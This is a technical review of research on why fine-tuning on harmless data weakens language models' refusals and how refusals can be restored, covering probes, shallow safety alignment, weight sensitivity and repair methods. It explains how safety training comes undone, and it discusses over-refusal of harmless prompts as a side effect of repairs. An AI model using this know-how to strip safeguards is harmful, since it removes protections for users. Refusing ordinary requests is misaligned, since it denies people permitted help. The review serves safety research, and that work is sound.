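A probe can score almost perfectly by relying on wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several chat models and got more than 98% accuracy on held-out requests from the same datasets. Accuracy fell sharply on new datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on one list of harmful requests detected only 29.0% of those in HarmBench.

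The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept the phrasing, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these harmless requests as harmful. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

Even a model that has learned nothing can appear to recognize harm in such a test. In an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace got AUROCs of about 0.9 or higher at the start of pretraining, when the weights were still random. The scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 after a language model reworded the test requests.

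This is a serious problem for the probe's result at the end of the request. If the frozen probe mainly detects wording, its success after fine-tuning shows only that the model still represents the words it has just read. The harmful and harmless requests in Cao and colleagues' main test came from different collections, so differences in style could have helped the probe a great deal.

The results hardly changed in a check that used pairs of requests with the same number of words. In another check on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming vocabulary, retention in models with weakened refusals was 0.96 at the end of the request and 0.80 at the end of the template. The loss at the end of the template was much smaller than in the main test.

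Requests from new collections were harder to classify. Even in the aligned models, the AUROC for telling new harmful requests from ordinary ones was only 0.83 to 0.96 at the end of the request. In models with weakened refusals, retention was 0.84 at the end of the request, compared with 0.46 at the end of the template. Some of the near-perfect separation in the main test therefore came from the choice of collections. Fine-tuning may also slightly weaken recognition, but the loss at the end of the template is far larger.

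Cao and colleagues also tried the aligned models' probes on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. At the end of the request, the probes flagged 1–6% of these, compared with 27–51% of the new harmful requests. The probes must respond to more than alarming words, or they would have flagged the two sets about equally often. At the end of the template, they flagged 97–99% of the harmful requests but also 47–83% of the harmless ones. Aligned models tend to refuse requests like those in OR-Bench-Hard, so this result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the state at the end of the template reflects refusal.

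Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor reading the end of the request would keep working after a customer fine-tunes the model. Judging by these figures, it would probably work about as well as before. But with the original threshold, it would miss about half or more of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, even in the aligned model.

### Information the model may not use

A probe shows what information is present in a hidden state, but the model may not use that information when it answers. For example, the length probe distinguished long requests from short ones in the aligned models with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, but that is no reason to think the models use length to decide whether to refuse. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token.

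A model can have information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones without having learned to refuse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on three base models with no safety training. The AUROCs were 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned models built from them. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining, which may be why a short run of fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

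In the reasoning traces that Yong and Bach studied, the models often called a request harmful and then helped anyway, which is evidence that doesn't depend on probes. But those models may differ from the ones in Cao and colleagues' study, which covers only supervised fine-tuning and mostly models that answer directly. Nobody has run the same frozen-probe test on models that lost refusals during DPO or reinforcement learning.

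### Harmful training data and audio models

A model also seems to still recognize harmful requests after training on harmful data. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of how harmful an instruction is.

Lee and colleagues applied frozen probes to six aligned models after training the models on 100 harmful examples. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and was usually higher than the roughly 0.84 of a classifier that used only word counts. But at the original threshold, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 measurements. The probes still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones. Their scores had shifted as a group, however, so the threshold no longer fell between the two kinds of request. Cao and colleagues found a milder version of this at the end of the template after benign training.

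In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) reach a similar conclusion about models that answer spoken questions. These models have an audio encoder, which converts sound into input for a language model. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings changed only the language model. In Audio Flamingo 3, compliance with harmful requests rose from 7.7% to as much as 32.1% after training on recordings chosen because they were similar in meaning to harmful requests. The signal along the refusal direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to about 8. Training on written transcripts of the same kind of recordings preserved much more of the signal.

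Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harmful content and have only stopped refusing. Their evidence that the models stopped refusing is stronger than their evidence that the models still detect harm. They infer continued detection from the encoder, which is identical before and after training. An identical encoder gives the language model the same input, but the language model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and they didn't test this with a harmfulness probe. Their refusal direction for a second model, Qwen2.5-Omni, is also weakly supported, because it comes from comparing refused requests with answered ones, and the original model had answered only one of 520.

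They also state that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both its detection of harmful requests and its refusal of them. They didn't test this, and Cao and colleagues' results for 138 text models contradict it.

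## Why do updates that never mention harm reach refusals?

Nobody has settled this, but two explanations fit the evidence best, and they work well together. Later training gives the model no practice in refusing, and refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, which almost any training changes. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

| Explanation | Why benign data weakens refusals | What it predicts |
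| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting | The new data gives no practice in refusing | Other unpracticed skills fade too, and mixing in some refusals prevents the loss |
| Gradient conflict | Certain examples push the weights against refusal | Removing those examples preserves refusals |
| Shallow safety training | Safety training changed mainly the first few tokens of answers | Most of the damage comes from updates to those tokens |
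| Sensitive directions | Refusals depend on a few directions in the weights | The damage depends on how far training moves the weights along them |

Gradient conflict can't be the whole cause, because the Llama model still lost most of its refusals when Guo and colleagues trained it on the least conflicting examples.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they are trained on something else, and a benign dataset has no examples that would correct a model that starts to refuse less.

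Later helpfulness training could make a model lose the ability to tell which requests are harmful, or it could make the model stop refusing requests it can still identify as harmful. Cao and colleagues' probes provide evidence against the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

Forgetting alone doesn't explain why refusals fade faster than other skills. Guo and colleagues tried to compare refusals with other recently taught skills by training models on science questions or news articles, then on 100 Alpaca examples. Most of these comparisons are unfair because the models had little to learn. The released Llama model answered 92.6% of the science questions correctly before the extra training and 90.9% after it.

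In the best comparison, refusals look more fragile than knowledge learned from news articles, though this is a single comparison between two very different kinds of score. Training the Qwen model on the articles raised its score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4. The score then fell to 37.9 after the Alpaca examples, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. Versions of the same model with extra safety training went from 0% harmful compliance to about 70%.

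One possible reason is that ordinary chat data exercises most of a chat model's habits but not refusal. Rosser and Lee found evidence for this in a study of Olmo 3, published on the Alignment Forum. They took the 7-billion-parameter model from just before post-training and trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think. They then studied seven behaviors, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

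For each behavior, Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained the model again. Removing the examples ranked highest for refusal made the model refuse less. For most of the other behaviors, removing the top-ranked examples reduced the behavior no more than removing random ones. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the other behaviors but didn't increase refusals. When Rosser and Lee trained the model on the coding problems plus the quarter of the examples ranked highest for refusal, refusals came back.

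So training only on code still gives a model indirect practice in presenting both sides, but none in refusing. Refusal was probably easy to filter out because its examples are few and distinctive. Safety prompts make up only about 4% of the full SFT dataset, so removing a well-chosen 10% could take out nearly all of them.

The study is limited because it tested how a model learns to refuse, and a model may lose that behavior in a different way. The training was also so brief that the model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3 Think. Filtering also didn't reliably remove another behavior that seemed to come from the SFT data, telling users that their feelings are valid.

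### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training is shallow. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 experiments on Alpaca and Dolly.) By shallow they mean that it changes the model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

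Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries and finishes 70% of the answers it starts. It then gives a harmful answer in 0.07% of tries. If later training raises the chance of starting to comply to 50%, the model gives a harmful answer in 35% of tries, even though it still finishes 70% of the answers it starts.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Qi and colleagues tested how much such an opening matters by using base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn from their training text how a sentence that starts with an apology usually continues.

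Safety training could therefore succeed by changing only the opening of a response, and it seems to do roughly that. Qi and colleagues compared an aligned model's probabilities with the base model's at each token of a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning may both fail to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In SFT, the people who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the model never sees an example of this. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful text that would be penalized.

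But how shallow the safety training is depends on the recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO safety training with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one.

### Why would a summary change the opening of a refusal?

Even harmless training data changes how a model begins its answers. Llama 2's chat version tends to start ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many datasets start directly with the content. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, which makes their gradients large. Qi and colleagues found much larger gradients for the first few tokens than for the rest in both SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries, and SQL Create Context, a dataset of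 database queries.

They suggest that these large updates also change the openings of refusals. The timing fits this explanation, since the first 10 updates caused almost 90% of the total rise in harmful compliance. On the database queries, the harmful compliance rate went from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first 10 updates and reached only 14.9% after more than 600. On the summaries, it was 22.1% after 10 updates and 25.5% at the end.

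To test the idea, Qi and colleagues changed the SFT loss so that the first five tokens could not move far from the aligned model's probabilities. The loss for each token is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

$y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. This is close to the ordinary SFT loss when $\beta_t$ is small, but a larger $\beta_t$ makes the gradient shrink quickly once the token becomes more likely than it is under the aligned model. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

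They also used a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates. The table shows the effect of each change separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 1.5% harmful compliance.

| Training data | Ordinary SFT | Ordinary SFT, warm-up | Constrained SFT | Constrained SFT, warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
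| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

The warm-up alone prevented nearly all the damage. Without the warm-up, the constraint did nothing on SAMSum but worked well on SQL. A version with the same weak constraint on every token worked about as well as the version that singled out the first five, at 3.9% on SAMSum and 3.3% on SQL. With the warm-up, adding the constraint made a large difference only when the training data was harmful. These results support the idea that a few large early updates cause the damage, but they don't show that the first tokens are the reason.

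Warming up the learning rate doesn't always preserve refusals, either. Cao and colleagues did this over the first 3% of their LoRA runs, about six updates, and most of the runs on instruction data still weakened refusals.

In another test, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat deeper safety training. They used 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the examples the response began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. After ordinary SFT on SAMSum, this version complied with 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original. The deeper training may explain the difference, but they didn't compare it with a model trained on plain refusals to the same 256 requests. Guo and colleagues found that 256 extra safety examples gave a newer Llama model no protection.

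The biggest problem for this explanation is that training can greatly change how a model starts its answers without weakening its refusals. Cao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves the hidden state at the end of the template, where the model computes the first token. Even in models that kept their refusals, the state moved by 0.84 times the distance between the average states for harmful and harmless requests. Training on MedQA also did little damage to refusals, although it teaches the model to begin with a multiple-choice letter, which is unusual for a chat model. Even a large change to the opening must therefore carry over to harmful requests to weaken refusals, and the theory doesn't explain why this happens more often after training on instructions than after training on exam questions.

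### A few sensitive directions

Other explanations concern the model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 2's chat models that matter for refusing but not for general skills. These parts made up only about 3% of the weights. Without them, the models answered more than 90% of harmful requests but kept most of their other abilities.

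Wei and colleagues found that freezing those weights helped protect refusals only against minor changes to the model, so fine-tuning probably does more than overwrite them. They suggest that it can create new paths around the original safety mechanism.

Later work describes sensitivity with the Fisher matrix, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter a model's answers. Let $g = \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the gradient for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It has one number per weight, which shows how fast the log-probability of the answer changes as that weight changes. The Fisher matrix $F$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers:

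$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^\top\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+\Delta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

The second formula gives the effect of a small change $\Delta$ to the weights. Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the model's answers are to movement in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If two directions have eigenvalues of 100 and 1, a step of length 0.1 changes the answers by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second.

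A few sharp directions should be easy to miss. If a model has 8 billion weights and refusals depend on 100 directions, a random update puts only about one part in 80 million of its squared length into them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation of how training reaches them anyway. They assume that the first updates are nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by

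$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g_{\text{new}} + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g_{\text{new}} + \dots$$

Here $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the new data, and $H$ is that loss's matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term barely moves the weights along the sensitive directions. If the second term does move them along those directions, the movement grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. At a rate of $t^4$, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

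Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under these conditions, but they didn't measure whether real training bends this way or whether the damage follows $t^4$. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, compliance typically rose at a steady pace for the first 50 updates and then leveled off, which doesn't look like the slow start and later acceleration of $t^4$ growth. The formula could still describe the first few updates, but most of the loss of safety would then remain unexplained.

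They tested a score for how strongly a finished model's weight change overlaps with the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned a small Llama and a small Qwen model on seven datasets and had a judge rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning, the score separated the ordinary datasets from those with harmful content, such as bad medical advice. But it missed the 100 Alpaca examples closest to harmful ones, which are benign and therefore the kind of data the theory is meant to explain. Training on these examples raised the Llama model's average rating from 1.11 to 3.70, slightly more than the bad medical advice did. After LoRA training, the score didn't clearly track the damage on any of the datasets.

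### Are the sensitive directions specific to safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no directions that serve safety alone. They computed how alignment had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen base models. They then trained the aligned models further, either on math problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along the main directions of the alignment change. The part kept from math training improved math scores more than an equally large part along random directions, and the part kept from harmful training made the models more harmful.

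The reverse test gave a matching result. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and math scores fell more sharply.

This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues because the two teams searched differently. Wei and colleagues first excluded everything important for general skills, so they could find small safety-specific parts that the main directions of a large weight change would hide.

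If Ponkshe and colleagues are right about the main directions, the ones that most affect refusals also most affect the model's other behavior. Benign training would then move along those directions from the start, which is a simpler route to refusals than the curved one. That would undermine the assumption that the first updates are nearly perpendicular to them.

### Sharpness before and after 100 examples

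Guo and colleagues combine the ideas of sensitive directions and shallow safety training. They propose that refusal depends on a narrow path near the model's output that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal, and that benign training disrupts this path. For each layer and module, they estimated one Fisher matrix from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and another from 100 science questions paired with correct answers.

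In the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for the science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27.1% for the science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%.

Part of this gap may arise because refusals tend to resemble one another, while the answers to 100 science questions all differ. Similar answers produce similar gradients, and if all the gradients were identical, a single direction would have a share of 1 for any behavior. A better comparison would use another behavior with near-identical answers, such as always greeting the user in the same way.

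Extra safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer, in the MLP's output matrix. The sharpness for science questions rose only 1.2-fold there.

The 11.2-fold rise may be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause. A true Fisher matrix is computed from the model's own answers, but Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals. Suppose a model refuses with probability $p = \sigma(z)$ and otherwise complies. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, so their method gives a sharpness of $(1-p)^2$. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, this value rises 100-fold, while the true value, $p(1-p)$, rises only about ninefold. A large rise could therefore mostly reflect refusals becoming less likely. This doesn't easily explain why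 sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the location of the rise is more informative than its size.

The order of events also fits poorly with their theory. They argue that refusals break easily because the path is sharp, which gives small updates large effects. But the version with extra safety training was much flatter than the released model just before the benign training, and it still complied with 59.6% of harmful requests afterward. The sharpness appeared along with the damage, so it can't explain why the refusals were fragile beforehand.

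### The margin and the patching test

Guo and colleagues also followed the decision to refuse through the layers. At the position where the answer begins, they applied the model's final output step to the hidden state of each layer, which gives a score $z_\ell(x)_t$ for every possible next token $t$. The refusal–compliance margin compares the best-scoring token from a list of refusal words, $R$, with the best from a list of compliance words, $C$:

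$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t\in R} z_\ell(x)_t \;-\; \max_{t\in C} z_\ell(x)_t$$

In the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, the average margin of refusal over compliance became positive near the output. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, and the average margin never became positive. This is good evidence that the model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply was stronger.

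To find the cause, they used activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal state with the same part from another. They gave both models the same harmful prompt and copied the aligned model's hidden state at the start of the answer into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. The effect of a patch at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m^{\text{tuned}}}{m^{\text{aligned}} - m^{\text{tuned}}}$$

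where $m^{(\ell)}$ is the final margin after the patch. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the aligned model's margin. At the last layer, the effect was 0.969. The reverse patch made the aligned model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change.

The test can't support that conclusion. After the last layer, the model only rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by one matrix to get the token scores. Copying the last hidden state therefore copies nearly everything that determines the margin, including the effects of any change in earlier layers. If all the damage had occurred in layer 5, this patch would still restore almost the whole margin. The missing 3.1% presumably comes from changes to the output step.

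The increases from one layer to the next are more informative. If a patch at the second-to-last layer restored little and one at the last layer restored nearly everything, there would be good reason to suspect the last layer. Even then, the cause could be in the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the last layer also uses and which the patch leaves as they were in the fine-tuned model.

Cao and colleagues found signs of the change much earlier in the network. At the end of the template, models with weakened refusals began to differ from other models in how they separated harmful and harmless requests at between 30% and 69% of the depth. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point. It was largest in the last third, so the late layers may amplify a change that starts earlier. Refusals also weakened in their LoRA runs, which trained only the attention modules,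 so the loss doesn't require changes to the late MLP weights. Neither result identifies the cause, because a probe can't show which differences affect the model's behavior.

### Which explanations fit together?

Forgetting, shallow safety training and sensitive directions explain different parts of the effect, so all three explanations could be true. The lack of refusals in the new data would explain why nothing corrects the drift. Shallow safety training would explain why changing a few tokens is enough to weaken refusals, and sensitive directions would explain why a small change to the weights can change those tokens. Gradient conflict would then help determine which examples do the most damage.

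They disagree about what would prevent the loss, and some simple experiments could separate them:

- **Leave the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss.** If updates to the opening do most of the damage, refusals should largely survive. If the cause is a lack of practice in refusing, they should still fade.
- **Put the aligned model's weights back one layer at a time.** If the fault is in the last layers, restoring those alone should bring back refusals. The probe results suggest that the middle layers may matter too.
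- **Save the model after each of the first 25 updates.** This would show whether damage accelerates as Springer and colleagues predict, or begins at once.

No one has directly tested any of these explanations on later DPO or reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning experiments by Qi, Springer, Guo, Cao and their colleagues all used SFT on fixed answers. Guo and colleagues used DPO in one experiment, but to teach refusals before the benign training.

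DPO weakens refusals partly because some preference pairs directly reward compliance. If both answers in a purely benign pair start with the same words, those words cancel out of the DPO loss, and the pair puts no direct pressure on the opening. If safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few words of a response, such pairs should do less damage than benign pairs with different openings.

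In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just written, so their openings are usually ones it already favors. Whether refusals weaken through forgetting or because safety training is shallow, they should then weaken only slightly, as most studies of RLVR on chat models have found. The small OLMo 2 models that lost refusals while learning arithmetic are an exception. Tracking the probability of each opening during that training would show whether the loss of refusals began with the openings.

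## Can refusals be restored afterwards?

Developers can usually restore refusals with very little training. In two sets of experiments, one to fifty examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful compliance back down. It is less clear whether repaired models refuse unfamiliar harmful requests, whether they also refuse harmless requests more often, and whether the repair lasts through another round of helpfulness training. Correcting preference pairs or choosing gentler training settings can prevent part of the loss, but a model that has already lost its refusals needs other treatment to restore them.

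### A handful of refusals

Guo and colleagues took Llama and Qwen models that had lost their refusals during training on Alpaca and fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with refusals. Ten of these pairs returned compliance on HEx-PHI to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. With their listed batch size of eight and five epochs, training on ten pairs takes only ten updates.

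The repair barely improved the models' other abilities. The table shows two test scores for the models fully fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Model and earlier safety examples | MMLU: before Alpaca | After Alpaca | After repair | BoolQ: before Alpaca | After Alpaca | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 66.5% | 30.6% | 32.7% | 85.5% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
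| Llama-3.1-8B, about 10,000 | 63.1% | 27.6% | 28.1% | 84.7% | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 74.0% | 49.3% | 53.6% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, about 10,000 | 73.7% | 48.5% | 50.7% | 85.6% | 78.6% | 65.5% |

MMLU rose slightly in all four models but stayed far below its original level. BoolQ fell by 10.6 and 13.0 points in the two models with the most earlier safety training. Practice in refusing may have made them more likely to answer "no", though Guo and colleagues don't test this. In the models trained on Alpaca with LoRA, which were less damaged before the repair, no score fell by more than a point during it.

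Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals by training on a single example for ten epochs. The example, chosen from 256 candidates, paired the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance on HEx-PHI after training on each of three benign datasets, and then after the repair.

| Model | Original | SQL Create Context | GSM8K | SAMSum |
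| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 18.5% → 0% | 7.6% → 0% | 30.9% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 45.2% → 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 27.0% → 9.7% | 14.5% → 9.1% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

Scores on the new tasks fell by at most 0.3 points. In a model whose training data also included harmful answers, adding more safety examples hardly improved refusals and noticeably lowered accuracy on the task.

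One example can have such a large effect because different refusals change the weights in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient of a single general refusal with the average gradient of all 256 candidates. On a scale from 0 to 1, their main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the model and the example.

That similarity is also a reason for caution, because an update that makes refusals more likely in general could also make the model refuse harmless requests. All nine repaired models in the table complied less often than the original model had, which could mean better safety or greater reluctance in general. A repaired Llama 2 model kept its MT-Bench score, so it can't have been refusing ordinary requests on a large scale. But MT-Bench doesn't test how models respond to harmless requests that look harmful, and neither team used a test that does.

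Guo and colleagues also tested the repair on only one safety benchmark, HEx-PHI. *SafeTune* warns that a single benchmark does not reliably measure a model's overall safety.

### Starting with an apology

Refusals can also come back without retraining. Guo and colleagues took two versions of Llama, both already trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and made them begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Harmful compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256.

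They argue that the model must still have had its knowledge about safety, because a fixed phrase adds none. Qi, Panda and colleagues got the same effect in base models, which have had no safety training, and this weakens the inference. The gap between 2.1% and 34.9% is more interesting, since the phrase was the same and only the earlier safety training differed.

A model that starts every answer with the apologetic phrase will also refuse harmless requests, such as those for recipes, so something has to decide when to use it. *HyperSafe* (2026) does this with a small second network built for each fine-tuned model. The network reads the fine-tuned model's activations, classifies each request, and sends the harmful ones to a refusal. The fine-tuned model answers the rest. Harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. However, the fine-tuned model's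 weights don't change, so anyone who downloads it can run it without the second network.

### Mixing refusals into the later stage

A developer who still controls the later training stage can add refusals to its data. In an early test of this, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca instructions, plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals. Without the additions, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding a few hundred examples, about 3% of the training data, made the model substantially safer.

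With 2,000 examples, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Its scores on general benchmarks barely moved, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem. Because Bianchi and colleagues started from base models, though, their experiment shows how few examples can teach refusals, but not how many would preserve an aligned model's refusals.

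In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on an aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it on GSM8K together with 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues, then tested it on two sets of harmful prompts. DirectHarm4 contains 400 blunt requests similar to the safety examples. GSM-Danger contains 100 prompts that begin like a math problem and end with a harmful request. In one, a man works out how much beer to buy for a party, then wants a post urging his friends to compete at drunk driving.

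The safety examples cut compliance with the blunt requests from 11.0% to 0.3%. They cut compliance with the disguised ones only from 22% to 14%, still well above the original model's 4%. These figures come from a single run, and every GSM-Danger prompt ends in a variation on the same request, but they are the most direct evidence that added refusals protect best against requests resembling the examples. Bianchi and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem, in which safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") worked less well against instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide").

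Mixing has worked better in some later tests than in others. Yong and Bach got the best result in 2025, when 50 examples of safety reasoning were enough to protect a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues tested Lisa, a method that feeds safety data into fine-tuning, on Llama 2 with database queries as the task. Compliance with harmful requests fell only from 15.4% to 12.0%, and the task score dropped from 99.4 to 94.3. But they were comparing Lisa with their own method, so they may not have found its best settings. Hsiung and colleagues tested added safety examples under harsher conditions, where the training data was explicitly harmful. The examples lowered the harmfulness rate by 15 to 29 percentage points but still left it above 40%.

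### A safety prompt only at deployment

Lyu and colleagues recommend a different precaution that needs no extra data. Many developers begin each conversation with a safety prompt that tells the model to be helpful but safe. They usually use the same prompt in training and deployment so that the model works under familiar conditions. Lyu and colleagues found it safer to fine-tune without the safety prompt and add it afterward. The table shows harmful compliance on DirectHarm4.

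| Model and training data | No safety prompt | Safety prompt in both | Safety prompt only at deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 11.0% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenOrca | 36.3% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ChatDoctor | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 22.8% | 27.0% | 4.5% |

A likely explanation is that training with the safety prompt includes thousands of examples where a full answer follows the prompt and none where a refusal does. If training omits the prompt, its earlier association with refusal stays mostly intact. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the effect is quite limited.

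The method also worked on unfamiliar requests. On GSM-Danger, the Llama model trained without the safety prompt and deployed with it complied with 5% of requests, compared with 12% for a model that had the prompt in both stages and the extra safety examples. Its accuracy on GSM8K was slightly lower, at 30.0% against 33.5% with the prompt in both stages. Lyu and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, which a safety prompt could easily increase.

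Their models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the comparison on newer ones. Cisco's security model shows that a system prompt can still make a large difference, but Cisco didn't compare training with and without the prompt. The method also depends on whoever runs the model, since a user of an open-weight model can delete the prompt.

### Repairing VibeThinker-3B

Latif and colleagues wanted a repair that would work without any safety prompt at deployment, and they tried it on VibeThinker-3B. They used evolution strategies, which improve a model by trial and error without computing gradients. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to the weights of each, and had every copy answer 10 requests. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers. The noise from the copies with better grades then counted positively toward the next update, and the noise from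 those with worse grades counted negatively:

$$d_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,d_t + \alpha\,\hat g_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the difference between the current weights and those of the released model, $\hat g_t$ is the weighted sum of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The factor $1-\alpha\lambda$ pulls the weights back toward the released model. With their values of $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\lambda = 10$, the pull removes 0.5% of the accumulated change in each round.

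The training set had only 30 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The reward favored refusing the harmful requests and helping with the harmless ones. For harmful requests, the final answer counted for three quarters of the grade and the reasoning trace for one quarter.

The table shows results on 200 other harmful requests, with eight tries each, and on 200 math problems. GRPO used the same reward but 1,000 training requests.

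| Version | Unsafe responses | Math score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies with the pull | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Evolution strategies without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

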